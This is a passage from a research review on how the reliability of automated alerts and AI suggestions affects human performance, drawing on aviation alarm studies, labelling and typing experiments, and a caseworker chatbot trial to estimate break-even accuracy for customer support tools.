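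One group watched the gauges unaided, and another heard an alert at every failure. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. Each group's alerts made four errors, with three false alarms and one miss in one group and three misses and one false alarm in the other. Pilots knew which kind of error would be more common, but not how often it would occur.

| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
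|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, quiet periods | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Ground objects found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

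Even the unreliable alerts more than halved pilots' response times when the pilots had little else to do, but left them far worse off than pilots with no alerts when they were busy inspecting a target. So even this one aid had no single crossover, since the reliability it needed to be helpful was below 60% for response time in quiet periods and above 60% in busy ones.

Wickens and Dixon also found in their synthesis that reliability mattered more under high workload. A pilot with time to spare can read the gauges herself, so a bad alert does little damage. A busy pilot has to depend on the alert, which makes a good one more valuable and a bad one more harmful. Similarly, a support agent with three chats open has less time to check a suggestion than an agent with one. A test run on a quiet morning may therefore miss the harm that suggestions do during a rush.

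The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because each group had about ten pilots, with only ten failures per pilot. The differences in finding ground objects were also only marginally significant.

### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can change behaviour in quite different ways. Following Joachim Meyer, researchers separate what people do when an alert sounds (compliance) from what they do when the aid is silent (reliance, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people come to distrust the alerts, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people can no longer take silence to mean that all is well.

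The pilots' eye movements partly fit this account. Those whose alerts often missed failures spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alerts, but when an alert sounded during a busy period, they looked at the gauges within 4 seconds. Pilots whose alerts were often false took 16 seconds to look, then spent about 7 more seconds checking the gauges before they responded.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with many more errors. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range on 40 of the 80 trials. The two imperfect aids were each right on 48 trials, or 60%. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

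False alarms hurt students' performance more than missed failures did. Students who heard false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for unaided students and 0.88 seconds for students whose aid missed failures. They were also worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings, while the students with the other aid were not significantly worse. Their joystick work suffered even before any alert had sounded, which suggests that false alarms had made them distrust the aid even when it was silent. They still went along with 35% of the false alarms, whereas students whose aid often missed failures overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

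Other experiments gave different results on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots watched for aircraft on a collision course while doing a joystick task. Twelve had alerts with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve had alerts with four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with more false alarms detected conflicts much more accurately and did better with the joystick. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of this difference, and they warn against extending the result to rare events, where most alerts may be false. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, describes a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95% reliable aid, in which false alarms did no more harm than misses.

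We therefore can't safely assume that false alarms are always the worse error. Both false alarms and misses have equivalents in support. A fraud warning on an innocent customer's chat takes up the agent's time and makes her slower to act on the next warning. A real fraud that the tool fails to flag can lead to an error of omission. Suggested replies are harder to divide into false alarms and misses. For aids that recommend decisions, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish wrong advice from missing advice. A wrong reply can mislead an agent, but if no reply appears, she can see that she has to write one.

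### How well the 70% figure has held up

The main re-analysis came from Rein and colleagues, who wanted to know whether air traffic controllers would benefit from software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. They objected to scoring results by statistical significance, because the same improvement can count as 0 in a small study and +1 in a large one. They instead measured each effect in standard deviations. They also dropped several of the original studies, mostly because these had no comparable unaided condition or reported only an average across several levels of reliability, and added three others. This gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the line

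Effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the original 70% figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained 24% of the variation in effects, and only 13% after Rein and colleagues removed two unusually large benefits.

Individual results varied widely, and knowing that an aid was right two-thirds of the time was not enough to predict whether it would help. One visual search aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations. Certified air traffic controllers did about as well with another 67% reliable aid as they did without it. In a drone simulation, an aid that was 80% reliable made results slightly worse.

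A more serious weakness is that all nine negative effects in the re-analysis came from two of Dixon and Wickens's own studies of simulated flight, one of which was the joystick experiment with its 32 false alarms. The aids either helped or made no difference in the other ten studies, so the crossover can't be estimated without those two. The harm is still credible, because the experiments show in some detail how it arises. But the evidence that aids become harmful at around 70% comes from a narrow set of tasks, and there is broader evidence that better aids help more.

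Later results near the threshold are inconclusive. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people with alarms that were 68.75% reliable and tended to miss problems still did better at monitoring than people with no alarms. But they had to work harder at dividing their attention, and their relative performance on another task declined. This is compatible with a crossover anywhere below about 69%, or with no crossover for that kind of alarm.

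Schuler's 2024 review still cites 70% as the point at which benefits outweigh drawbacks. That figure is a fair summary of the 2007 data, but the re-analysis suggests that it is a rough average for alarms, mostly in simulators, and that the true value could be as low as 40%. The re-analysis therefore doesn't support rejecting a support tool at 68% and approving one at 72%.

### Depending on bad aids and neglecting good ones

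An aid that is often wrong can do harm, largely because people keep relying on it. If they ignored it, they could do about as well as they would alone, apart from the distraction. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may continue to depend on an aid below the crossover even when they would do better without it.

People adjust to the accuracy of alerts to some extent. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which participants did two tasks at once. When the share of alerts that were true rose by 10 percentage points, people followed alerts without checking about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. Below roughly 70% true alerts, people checked more often than they followed blindly. The resemblance to Wickens and Dixon's crossover may be a coincidence, because Schuler's figure describes what people did rather than whether it helped, and the data on checking alerts come from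 only three papers.

People can differ widely around averages like these. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* (2023), gave 41 students an aid for spotting people in photographs while they did a joystick task. The aid was right on 80 of 100 trials, and 70% of its alerts were true. Students could open the photographs to check, but this took them away from the joystick. On average, they followed 29% of alerts without checking in the first quarter of the experiment and 54% in the last. By the end, about 15 students were following more than 90% of alerts without checking, and about as many were following fewer than 10% that way.

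The students' scores for spotting people didn't improve during the experiment, but their joystick scores rose by about 30%. They had learned to use the aid to free their attention for the joystick task. If support agents with several open chats do the same, better suggestions might shorten handling times without improving correctness.

Even when an aid is very accurate, people get less from it than they could. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images made of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven mathematical rules for combining two opinions. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone, the two make errors independently, and neither favours one colour. Some of the rules then give these results:

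| How the person combines the two opinions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 80% |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 86.5% |
| Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | 92% |
| Always copies the aid | 93% |
| Weighs both opinions ideally, by skill and strength of evidence | 95.5% |

The last rule comes from signal detection theory, where d′ is a measure of the ability to tell two states apart (zero means guessing). If the person's and the aid's errors are independent, the best possible d′ for the pair is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Here that is √(1.68² + 2.95²), or 3.40, which corresponds to 95.5% correct answers.

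Bartlett and McCarley's participants performed closest to the two least efficient rules, far below the ideal. In the example above, those rules are the coin toss and siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements, and both do worse than always copying the aid. It made little difference whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed how strong the evidence was. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports similar results, and also that people combined their judgements with an aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs with each other.

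Clinicians also did worse than the AI advising them in four of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies. But participants in the dot task had nothing to look up. A support agent who can open the payment record may have a good reason to override the model, and so may do better than the dot-task participants did.

### From alarms to suggested replies

An alert has only two possible answers, so someone who knows it is wrong also knows the right one, whereas an agent who rejects a diagnosis from Chen and colleagues' manual still has 54 other kinds of request to choose from. If problems are present half the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and an aid with 70% reliability is only modestly better. Guessing among 55 equally common kinds of request is right about 2% of the time, so a model with 70% accuracy supplies far more information. Suggestions should therefore become useful at a lower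 accuracy than alerts do, particularly for agents who don't know the manual well.

Open-text suggestions complicate the comparison further. A suggested reply can cite the right policy but the wrong amount, which an agent can fix in a few seconds. It can also take much longer to check than a gauge. A count of hits and false alarms doesn't measure partial correctness or the time needed to check and fix a reply.

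Reliability also differs from suggestion accuracy because it includes cases where the aid correctly gave no alert, while suggestion accuracy counts only the suggestions that agents see. The closest equivalent in the alarm studies is the share of alerts that are true, and Rein and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between this share and the benefit of an aid. One aid in their data missed 60% of targets, and 60% of its alerts were false. It still counted as 95% reliable because targets were rare, and people did better with it than without it.

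Rare events have the same effect in support. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chats involve a stolen account, and a tool flags 8 of them along with 40 innocent ones. It classifies 958 chats correctly, so its reliability is almost 96%, but only 17% of its warnings are true. A tool that never raised a warning would be 99% reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict-prediction software, whose reliability was above 72% when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below 39% when they counted none. That choice determined whether the software was above the crossover or well below it.

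The crossover also doesn't account for unaided accuracy, which affects the break-even accuracy for correctness. The drone pilots caught at least 92% of failures unaided, so alerts with 60% reliability could do little to improve detection. The 2007 synthesis also excluded aids that had information their users lacked, whereas support models can retrieve policies and records that an agent hasn't read. If the retrieved information is correct, this is another reason to expect a lower threshold in support.

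Suggested actions may call for a higher figure than 70%. Onnasch and Wickens (2013) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that harm becomes more likely when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts to select actions. A suggested refund, for example, includes a decision that a diagnosis such as "disputed charge" would leave to the agent.

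## Experiments with suggested text and labels: seconds saved and seconds lost

A support agent has to read a suggested reply before she knows whether it is useful. Researchers have timed this extra work in experiments on typing, email and data labelling. Suggestions saved the most time when they replaced a lot of work at once, such as writing a whole email. When they replaced only a few words, they often saved no time or slowed people down.

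### Noticing, reading, judging

Before sending, editing or discarding a suggestion, an agent has to look away from the customer's message or her own typing, read the suggestion and judge whether it fits the case. This takes time even if the suggestion is useless.

*A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) makes the same point about the words that phone keyboards suggest. In a simulation described in The Conversation's *Do you use predictive text*, researchers assumed that hitting a key takes 0.26 seconds and that looking at a suggested word and selecting it takes 0.45 seconds. A correct suggestion must therefore replace at least two keystrokes to save time.

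Suppose that looking at the suggestions also takes 0.45 seconds when the right word isn't there. If the right word would save a typist five keystrokes, looking saves time on average when the word is there more than 35% of the time. If it would save only two, the word has to be there more than 87% of the time. Suggestions can therefore be less accurate when a correct one saves more work.

People have to guess these odds as they type. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026) models typists who are sometimes unsure of a word's spelling and have only a rough idea of how many keystrokes a suggestion would save. A support agent's guess is harder because she also has to consider whether the suggestion is accurate.

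### Clinicians labelling medical notes

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) timed correct and wrong suggestions separately in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 participants, all medical graduates or third- or fourth-year medical students, each spent about eight hours marking clinical terms in doctors' notes and matching each term to a list of more than 400,000 standard concepts. An abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The task is similar to diagnosing a customer's problem from a very long list of request types.

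In the first half of the experiment, the clinicians highlighted each term themselves. One group then searched for the label unaided, and two groups first saw a list of ten suggested labels. The list included a correct label for 83% of terms in one group and 73% in the other, where the researchers had removed some correct labels. Clinicians with a list took a median of 3 seconds to choose a label, and those without one took 6 seconds. On difficult terms, for which the model had no correct label to offer, everyone took about 10 seconds. Lists without a correct label therefore added no measurable time, and these results don't imply an accuracy below which suggestions would slow clinicians down.

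The bad lists made clinicians less accurate, mainly on terms that the model could usually handle. When the researchers removed the correct label for one of these terms, clinicians searched beyond the list 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the difficult terms. They marked and labelled 53% of these terms correctly, while the other two groups got 76% right. They had apparently learned which terms the model handled well and checked less when they expected it to be right.

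In the second half, the software marked about three-quarters of the terms in advance and filled in a label for each. Clinicians could accept a label with one click, change it or delete it. The labels were correct 85% of the time. When a label was correct, clinicians took a median of 5 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for those working from scratch. When it was wrong, they took an average of 5 seconds longer than those working from scratch. They also spent an average of 5 seconds on each passage that the software should not have marked.

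A correct label saved 2 seconds and a wrong one added 5, so the break-even accuracy is 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%. At the experiment's 85% accuracy, labels would save slightly less than a second each on average, and Levy and colleagues describe the gains as slim.

The 71% is rough because it combines a difference between medians with an average, and a few very slow cases can raise an average well above the median. If correct labels saved an average of 3 seconds, the break-even accuracy would be 63%, and if they saved 1 second, it would be 83%. The comparison times are also uncertain because only three clinicians worked without filled-in labels. The clock started when a clinician clicked on a suggestion, so the measured times leave out the time spent noticing it.

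The 71% is probably close to Wickens and Dixon's 70% by chance, since it measures only time on a single task. The same clinicians also had no such threshold when they chose from a list instead of correcting a filled-in label.

Time spent repairing wrong labels would also raise the break-even accuracy. Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the fully correct suggestions, but the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. If each wrong label they accepted took a minute to repair later, the break-even accuracy would be about 88%. Ten clinicians let the software label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance. The share of wrong labels accepted ranged from 8% to 58%, and neither the clinician who accepted the smallest share nor the one who accepted the largest stood out for skill in the first half.

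Some clinicians saw a flag showing whether the model had high or low confidence in each label. High-confidence labels were right 90% of the time and low-confidence labels 70%. But clinicians who saw the flags corrected wrong labels no more often than those who didn't, and some said they paid the flags little attention.

The filled-in labels also led clinicians to miss terms that the software had not marked. The median clinician with suggestions found 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without. On average, clinicians with suggestions found 12% fewer of these terms than they had of similar terms in the first half, while those without found 4% more. The clinicians with suggestions didn't notice the change. All of them said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark, and one whose share had fallen from 63% to 37% reported double-checking for missed terms. Asking support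 agents whether they still read messages carefully would therefore probably not reveal such omissions.

### Sorting customers' questions

*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to customer support. In it, 54 crowdworkers sorted 79 questions to a telecommunications company into 21 kinds of request, such as "Swap Device" and "Network Complaints". One group saw all 21 labels in alphabetical order. The other two groups saw a model's five most probable labels, with its confidence in each, and could click a button to see the rest. One of these two groups had a weaker model.

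| | No suggestions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top label correct | – | 44% | 59% |
| Correct label among the five shown | – | 86% | 94% |
| Questions people labelled correctly | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per question | 9.4 s | 8.8 s | 9.1 s |
| Time when the five labels were enough | – | 6.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Time when people opened the full list | – | 14.7 s | 18.4 s |
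| How often people opened the full list | – | 29% | 17% |
| Wrong top labels that people accepted | – | 11% | 26% |

Both models saved a little time overall. With the weaker model, people saved 2.9 seconds when the five suggested labels were enough and lost 5.3 seconds when they opened the full list. To break even, the five labels had to be enough for 65% of questions, and they were enough for 71%. With the stronger model, the break-even point was 81%, and the five labels were enough for 83%.

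These thresholds are probably too high, because people probably opened the full list on harder questions, which would have taken longer anyway. The full list was sorted by the model's confidence, so labels kept changing places, and several people said they wanted alphabetical order. Desmond and colleagues suspect that the changing order made searching much slower. A fixed order might therefore lower the break-even accuracy without any change to the model.

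People who saw the weaker model's suggestions labelled questions more accurately than people who worked unaided, even though the model's top label was right only 44% of the time. When the top label was wrong, people usually rejected it, and the correct label was usually among the other four suggestions.

The stronger model's suggestions didn't make people more accurate than the weaker model's did. Its top label was wrong less often, but people accepted a much larger share of its errors. As a result, they followed a wrong top label on about 11% of all questions, compared with 6% for the weaker model. Desmond and colleagues suggest that people came to distrust the weaker model because it often made mistakes with high confidence. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and only the weaker model's improvement over no suggestions was statistically significant. Still, raising a model's accuracy by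 15 points may not make agents more accurate.

### Words, phrases and whole drafts

Suggestions for very short texts can slow people down without improving their answers. *Autocompletion interfaces make crowd workers slower, but their use promotes response diversity* (Liu and Bagrow, 2018) reports a 2017 experiment in which 176 crowdworkers named a category for things such as Finland or citric acid. Half of them saw a menu of possible completions as they typed. The median time from the first keystroke to submitting the answer was 12.1 seconds with the menu and 7.6 seconds without it, and the answers given with the menu were no better.

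Most of the difference in time came after people had stopped typing, presumably while they read the menu. Typing took only about 2 seconds without suggestions, so even perfect suggestions could have saved almost no time. Both groups got faster with practice, but the group with the menu remained slower. On the tenth question, people with the menu still took about 8 seconds between their last keystroke and submitting, twice as long as those without it.

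Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, tested suggestions from a language model, GPT-2, on longer texts. Their 156 participants each wrote four emails of about 46 words, with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases of up to four words shown at a time. The emails took an average of 196 seconds with no suggestions, 188 with one, 209 with three and 247 with six. Only the increases at six phrases were statistically significant.

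People were more likely to find a phrase they wanted when they saw more suggestions. They accepted a phrase from 10% of the lists with one suggestion and 19% of those with six, and they edited phrases accepted from longer lists less often. But choosing a phrase took 5.5 seconds from a list of six, compared with 2.4 seconds from a single suggestion, so an operator who tracked only the acceptance rate would pick the slowest design.

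Writers' language skills may matter too. With one suggestion, people who weren't native English speakers took 215 seconds instead of 234, while native speakers took 148 instead of 140. These differences could be due to chance, but they fit the general pattern that suggestions save more time for people who find the work harder.

Whole drafts did much better. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 120 people played legislators' staff and answered three emails from constituents. A third wrote unaided, a third could request suggested sentences from GPT-3, five at a time, and a third could request a complete draft.

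Answering all three emails took an average of 16.4 minutes unaided, 15.8 with suggested sentences and 8.5 with drafts. People with suggested sentences asked for help between six and seven times per email and accepted about half of what they asked for. They spent almost 4 minutes in total choosing among sentences, which used up nearly all the time they saved on writing. People with drafts made one big decision per email instead of many small ones. They wrote somewhat shorter replies, but they also spent less time per word, and other people rated their replies as more helpful.

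Drafts also make it easy to send something without much thought. Participants sent 26% of replies exactly as GPT-3 had written them and discarded the draft in only 2 of 120 cases. Fu and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so the experiment can't show how many false statements participants would have caught. The drafts saved about 157 seconds per email. If a false statement took half an hour to correct, sending one in about 9% of emails would cancel the saving.

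These experiments used a simple word search, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Current models write far better text, which should need less editing, but people don't read any faster than they did in 2017. The finding that reading several short suggestions can take more time than the suggestions save is therefore likely to hold up better than any estimate of how often people accept them.

### Comparing several levels of quality

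Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, varied accuracy directly. Their 36 participants copied phrases on a computer, a tablet and a phone, with three suggested words on screen. The researchers defined accuracy as the share of keystrokes a person could save by taking every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared, and set it at 10%, 50% or 90%, with 12 people at each level. At 50%, the right word typically appeared when the person had typed about half of it.

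On the computer, suggestions didn't make people faster even at 90% accuracy. People mostly ignored them, saving only 15% of keystrokes when they could have saved 90%. On the tablet and phone, people saved 55% and 62% of keystrokes at the highest accuracy, and typed faster. At 50% accuracy, suggestions brought no clear gain in speed on any device. The break-even accuracy on phones and tablets may therefore be well above 50%, and there may be none for fast typists on a computer.

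Before the experiment, participants typed an average of 76.5 words a minute on their computers. At that speed, typing a four-word phrase takes about 3 seconds, less time than the writers in Buschek and colleagues' study needed to choose one from a list of three or six. Most support agents who answer chats also use a full keyboard, so they will probably gain little from suggestions that only save typing, and more from suggestions that save them a search or a decision.

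Phone users often accept suggestions that slow them down. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analysed 15,162 people typing on mobile devices and found that slower typists used suggestions more often but lost time as a result. Enjoyment is also a poor guide to whether suggestions save time. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction depended strongly on accuracy, even where speed barely changed. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred suggestions that updated after every keystroke, although the updates slowed them down.

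Correcting a speech transcript is more like editing a draft, because the person has to find mistakes in existing text. Gaur and colleagues (2016) ran two studies in which crowdworkers started from software transcripts of varying accuracy. Starting from a transcript was slower than typing from scratch unless its word error rate was below 30%. This rate is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. The researchers warn that transcribers may not realise when a transcript is too poor to be worth fixing, which would explain why they don't delete it and start again.

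This threshold is also near 70%, but it refers to the share of correct words rather than correct suggestions. If 70% of words are right and errors are independent, fewer than 3% of ten-word sentences contain no mistake. People in this experiment could therefore save time even when almost every sentence needed fixing. The equivalent in customer support would be a reply with many small errors that an agent can see at a glance, rather than a set of replies in which 30% cite the wrong policy.

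Bao, Ahmed and Stuerzlinger tested a similar error rate in *The Effects of Errors in Speech Transcription*. They had people enter phrases by voice and added believable errors to the recognised text for some of them. The 33% error rate didn't significantly change people's performance, but interviews suggested that the choice of phrases may have caused this result. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out that the errors slowed people down.

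Typing live speech from scratch may not be realistic. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 75 people without professional training corrected automatic captions as they appeared, improving them enough that deaf and hard-of-hearing users rated them as understandable. Even flawed text was a useful starting point here. An agent on a telephone call is in a similar position if the software drafts her notes, because she can't stop the conversation to write them herself.

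### Live chats with advice

Aviv, Oshrat and colleagues (2021), in *Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators*, tested suggestions in simulated support work. Their 29 participants played agents answering questions about US student loans from two or three customers at once. A model could suggest questions to ask, information to give or resources such as calculators, or it could suggest nothing. Each participant did one session with suggestions and one without, and about half had the suggestions first.

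With two customers, the average session lasted 34.5 minutes with suggestions and 39.3 without, a reduction of 12%. With three, it lasted 23.7 minutes with suggestions and 30.7 without, a reduction of 23%. Most of the reductions in time were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups of 15 and 14 participants. Participants with two customers also reported a lower workload when they had suggestions.

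People who had suggestions in their first session became slower when they lost them in the second, although practice should have made them faster. Their sessions lengthened from 34.3 to 37.4 minutes with two customers and from 24.9 to 28.7 minutes with three. This makes it more plausible that the suggestions really saved time.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show how accurate suggestions must be to save agents time. In tests on recorded chats, the right advice was among the model's top two choices 87% of the time, but Aviv and colleagues don't report how often the model was right during the timed sessions, or whether customers received correct information about loans. Bots played the customers in the sessions with three chats, so the times may differ in real conversations.

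An earlier version of the tool relied on participants to tag important facts in the chat. They did so with two customers, but with three they tagged much less or stopped, and the suggestions got worse. Aviv and colleagues then automated the tagging. A support tool that needs agents to enter information could likewise become less accurate when agents are busiest.

Banerjee, Poser and colleagues (2023), in *A System for Human-AI collaboration for Online Customer Support*, recorded how 18 support agents used suggested answers to common questions about internships abroad. The agents sent an average of 16 messages each. They used six suggestions, edited two of them, and clicked the discard button 15 times. Under LivePerson's assumed timings, the six answers would save about 140 seconds and the 15 discards would waste 75. Most agents said they saved time deciding what to say, but Banerjee and colleagues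 did not time a comparison group.

In the chats used to train this model, 79% of messages needed no suggestion. Training it on more of these messages made it better at withholding unneeded suggestions but worse at finding the right answer when an agent needed one. The researchers consider withholding unneeded suggestions more important, because each one gives the agent more to read.

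## A randomised experiment with benefits caseworkers at ten levels of accuracy

Caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits do work much like customer support. They answer the public's questions, often while the person waits, and the right answer depends on detailed rules and the person's circumstances. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Californian nonprofits on the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps low-income households buy food. Most of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggested answer with each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

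### Ten chatbots, from 53% to 100% correct

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions with four or five options. A card above each question listed the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid if the client is 60 or older, but not if the client is younger and has no legal disability.

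The questions were deliberately hard. The researchers had GPT-4 draft them from errors common in official audits of SNAP cases. State auditors then revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, but they covered many programmes besides SNAP and said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work.

The control group of 31 caseworkers saw no suggestions, and the other 94 saw one with every question. Gosciak and colleagues prepared the suggestions in advance by putting each question to two OpenAI models many times. With SNAP experts, they picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any usable wrong answers. They had wrong suggestions for only 35 of the 89 questions in the study, and for at most 21 of the 45 that any one caseworker saw.

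They then randomly assigned each caseworker in the larger group to see 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 or 21 wrong suggestions. In effect, this created ten chatbots with accuracies from 100% down to 53%. The three most accurate chatbots had 15 to 19 caseworkers each, while the other seven had 5 to 8, so the results are more reliable when neighbouring accuracy levels are grouped than at any single level.

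| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of their chatbots | Caseworkers' correct answers | Gain over unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 27 points |

Caseworkers did better with chatbots in the lowest band than without them, even though those chatbots were less accurate on average than Wickens and Dixon's 70% crossover for alarms. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 2 to 14 points. The average gain across all caseworkers who saw suggestions was 21 points, but this is a poor guide to the gain from a typical chatbot because more than half of those caseworkers had a nearly perfect one.

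Gosciak and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores, with everything in percentage points:

Gain = 0.565 × chatbot accuracy − 27.3

The gain is zero at an accuracy of about 48%, which is the break-even accuracy for correctness on the whole test. This figure is a small extrapolation because it is just below the accuracy of the least accurate chatbot in the experiment.

### The underreliance plateau

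In all three bands, caseworkers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, by 6 points with the weakest chatbots and 22 points with the best. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people's accuracy levels off and stays below the AI's. They say it starts when the chatbot's accuracy reaches about 80%.

The shortfall is large, especially on hard questions. Unaided caseworkers got 22% of these right. Caseworkers who were shown only correct suggestions got 65% right, so they missed about a third even though the right answer was on the screen.

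The evidence that scores level off is weaker. Caseworkers with chatbots in the top band scored only 3 points higher than those in the middle band, but the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −4 to +10 points. The results also fit a straight line well, with each 10-point improvement in chatbot accuracy adding about 6 points to caseworkers' scores. That line predicts gains of 8, 22 and 28 points in the three bands, and the actual gains were 8, 24 and 27. With only 17 caseworkers in the middle band, the experiment can't distinguish a plateau from a steady rise.

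The shortfall would grow even if caseworkers' accuracy rose steadily with the chatbot's. If they always reject the same share of correct suggestions, they reject a larger number as the chatbot improves, because more of its suggestions are correct. An operator choosing between models with 87% and 98% accuracy should therefore expect agents' accuracy to differ by less than 11 points, perhaps by 6 and possibly not at all.

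Gosciak and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of trust. Their suggestions did not quote policy documents, and they had asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so caseworkers who doubted a suggestion could check it only against their own knowledge. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment, built by the company Nava, does quote the relevant policy. The researchers are studying whether such quotations make caseworkers more accurate. They are more cautious about warning users that a chatbot can be wrong, because warnings may also make people reject correct suggestions more often.

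### The effect of a single suggestion

Whole-test scores combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues separated the two by looking at the 35 questions that had both a correct and a wrong suggestion available. Unaided caseworkers got 38% of these right. Caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion got 73% right, and those who saw a wrong one got 18.5%, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

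The earlier formula for correctness, p* = (b − w)/(c − w), gives a break-even accuracy of (38.0 − 18.5)/(72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. (The paper's text gives the harm of a wrong suggestion as 18 points instead of 19.5, which would lower the break-even to 34%.) The standard errors imply a range of roughly 27% to 44%, which doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The paper's figures allow the same calculation for subsets of the 35 questions. The subsets in the table overlap.

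| Questions | Number | Unaided (b) | After a correct suggestion (c) | After a wrong suggestion (w) | Break-even (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable questions | 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| Three questions that every caseworker answered | 3 | 58% | 82% | 25% | 59% |
| Answer depends on the client's circumstances | 4 | 33% | 68% | 7% | 43% |

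In most rows, break-even accuracy is close to caseworkers' unaided accuracy. This is what the formula predicts for people who can't tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose a caseworker follows a share a of all suggestions, whether they are correct or not, and otherwise answers as she would have unaided. Then:

c = a + (1 − a)b

w = (1 − a)b

p* = (b − w)/(c − w) = ab/a = b

In this simple model, the gain from suggestions is a × (p − b), where a is the share of suggestions the caseworker follows, p is the chatbot's accuracy and b is her accuracy without it. Following more suggestions increases both the gain from a good chatbot and the loss from a bad one, but the break-even point stays at p = b.

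The model fits the experiment surprisingly well. On the 35 questions, the difference between c and w implies that caseworkers followed about 54% of suggestions. With that rate, the model predicts they would be right 72% of the time after a correct suggestion and 17% after a wrong one, close to the actual 73% and 18.5%. The line fitted to the whole test also has the model's form, since 0.565 × accuracy − 27.3 equals 0.565 × (accuracy − 48.3), and 48.3% is close to the 49% that unaided caseworkers scored. So the break-even accuracy was higher on the whole test than on the 35 questions mainly because the whole test was easier.

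An operator with no evidence that agents catch the AI's errors should therefore start by assuming that break-even accuracy equals the agents' unaided accuracy. Break-even accuracy is lower for agents who do catch errors. In the earlier example, it was 69% for agents who were right 80% of the time unaided.

### Why errors did most harm on easy questions

A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on easy questions, 32 on medium ones and 9 on hard ones. Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions correctly unaided, so a wrong suggestion could cause errors they would not otherwise have made. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers did no better than guessing, and a wrong suggestion usually replaced one wrong answer with another.

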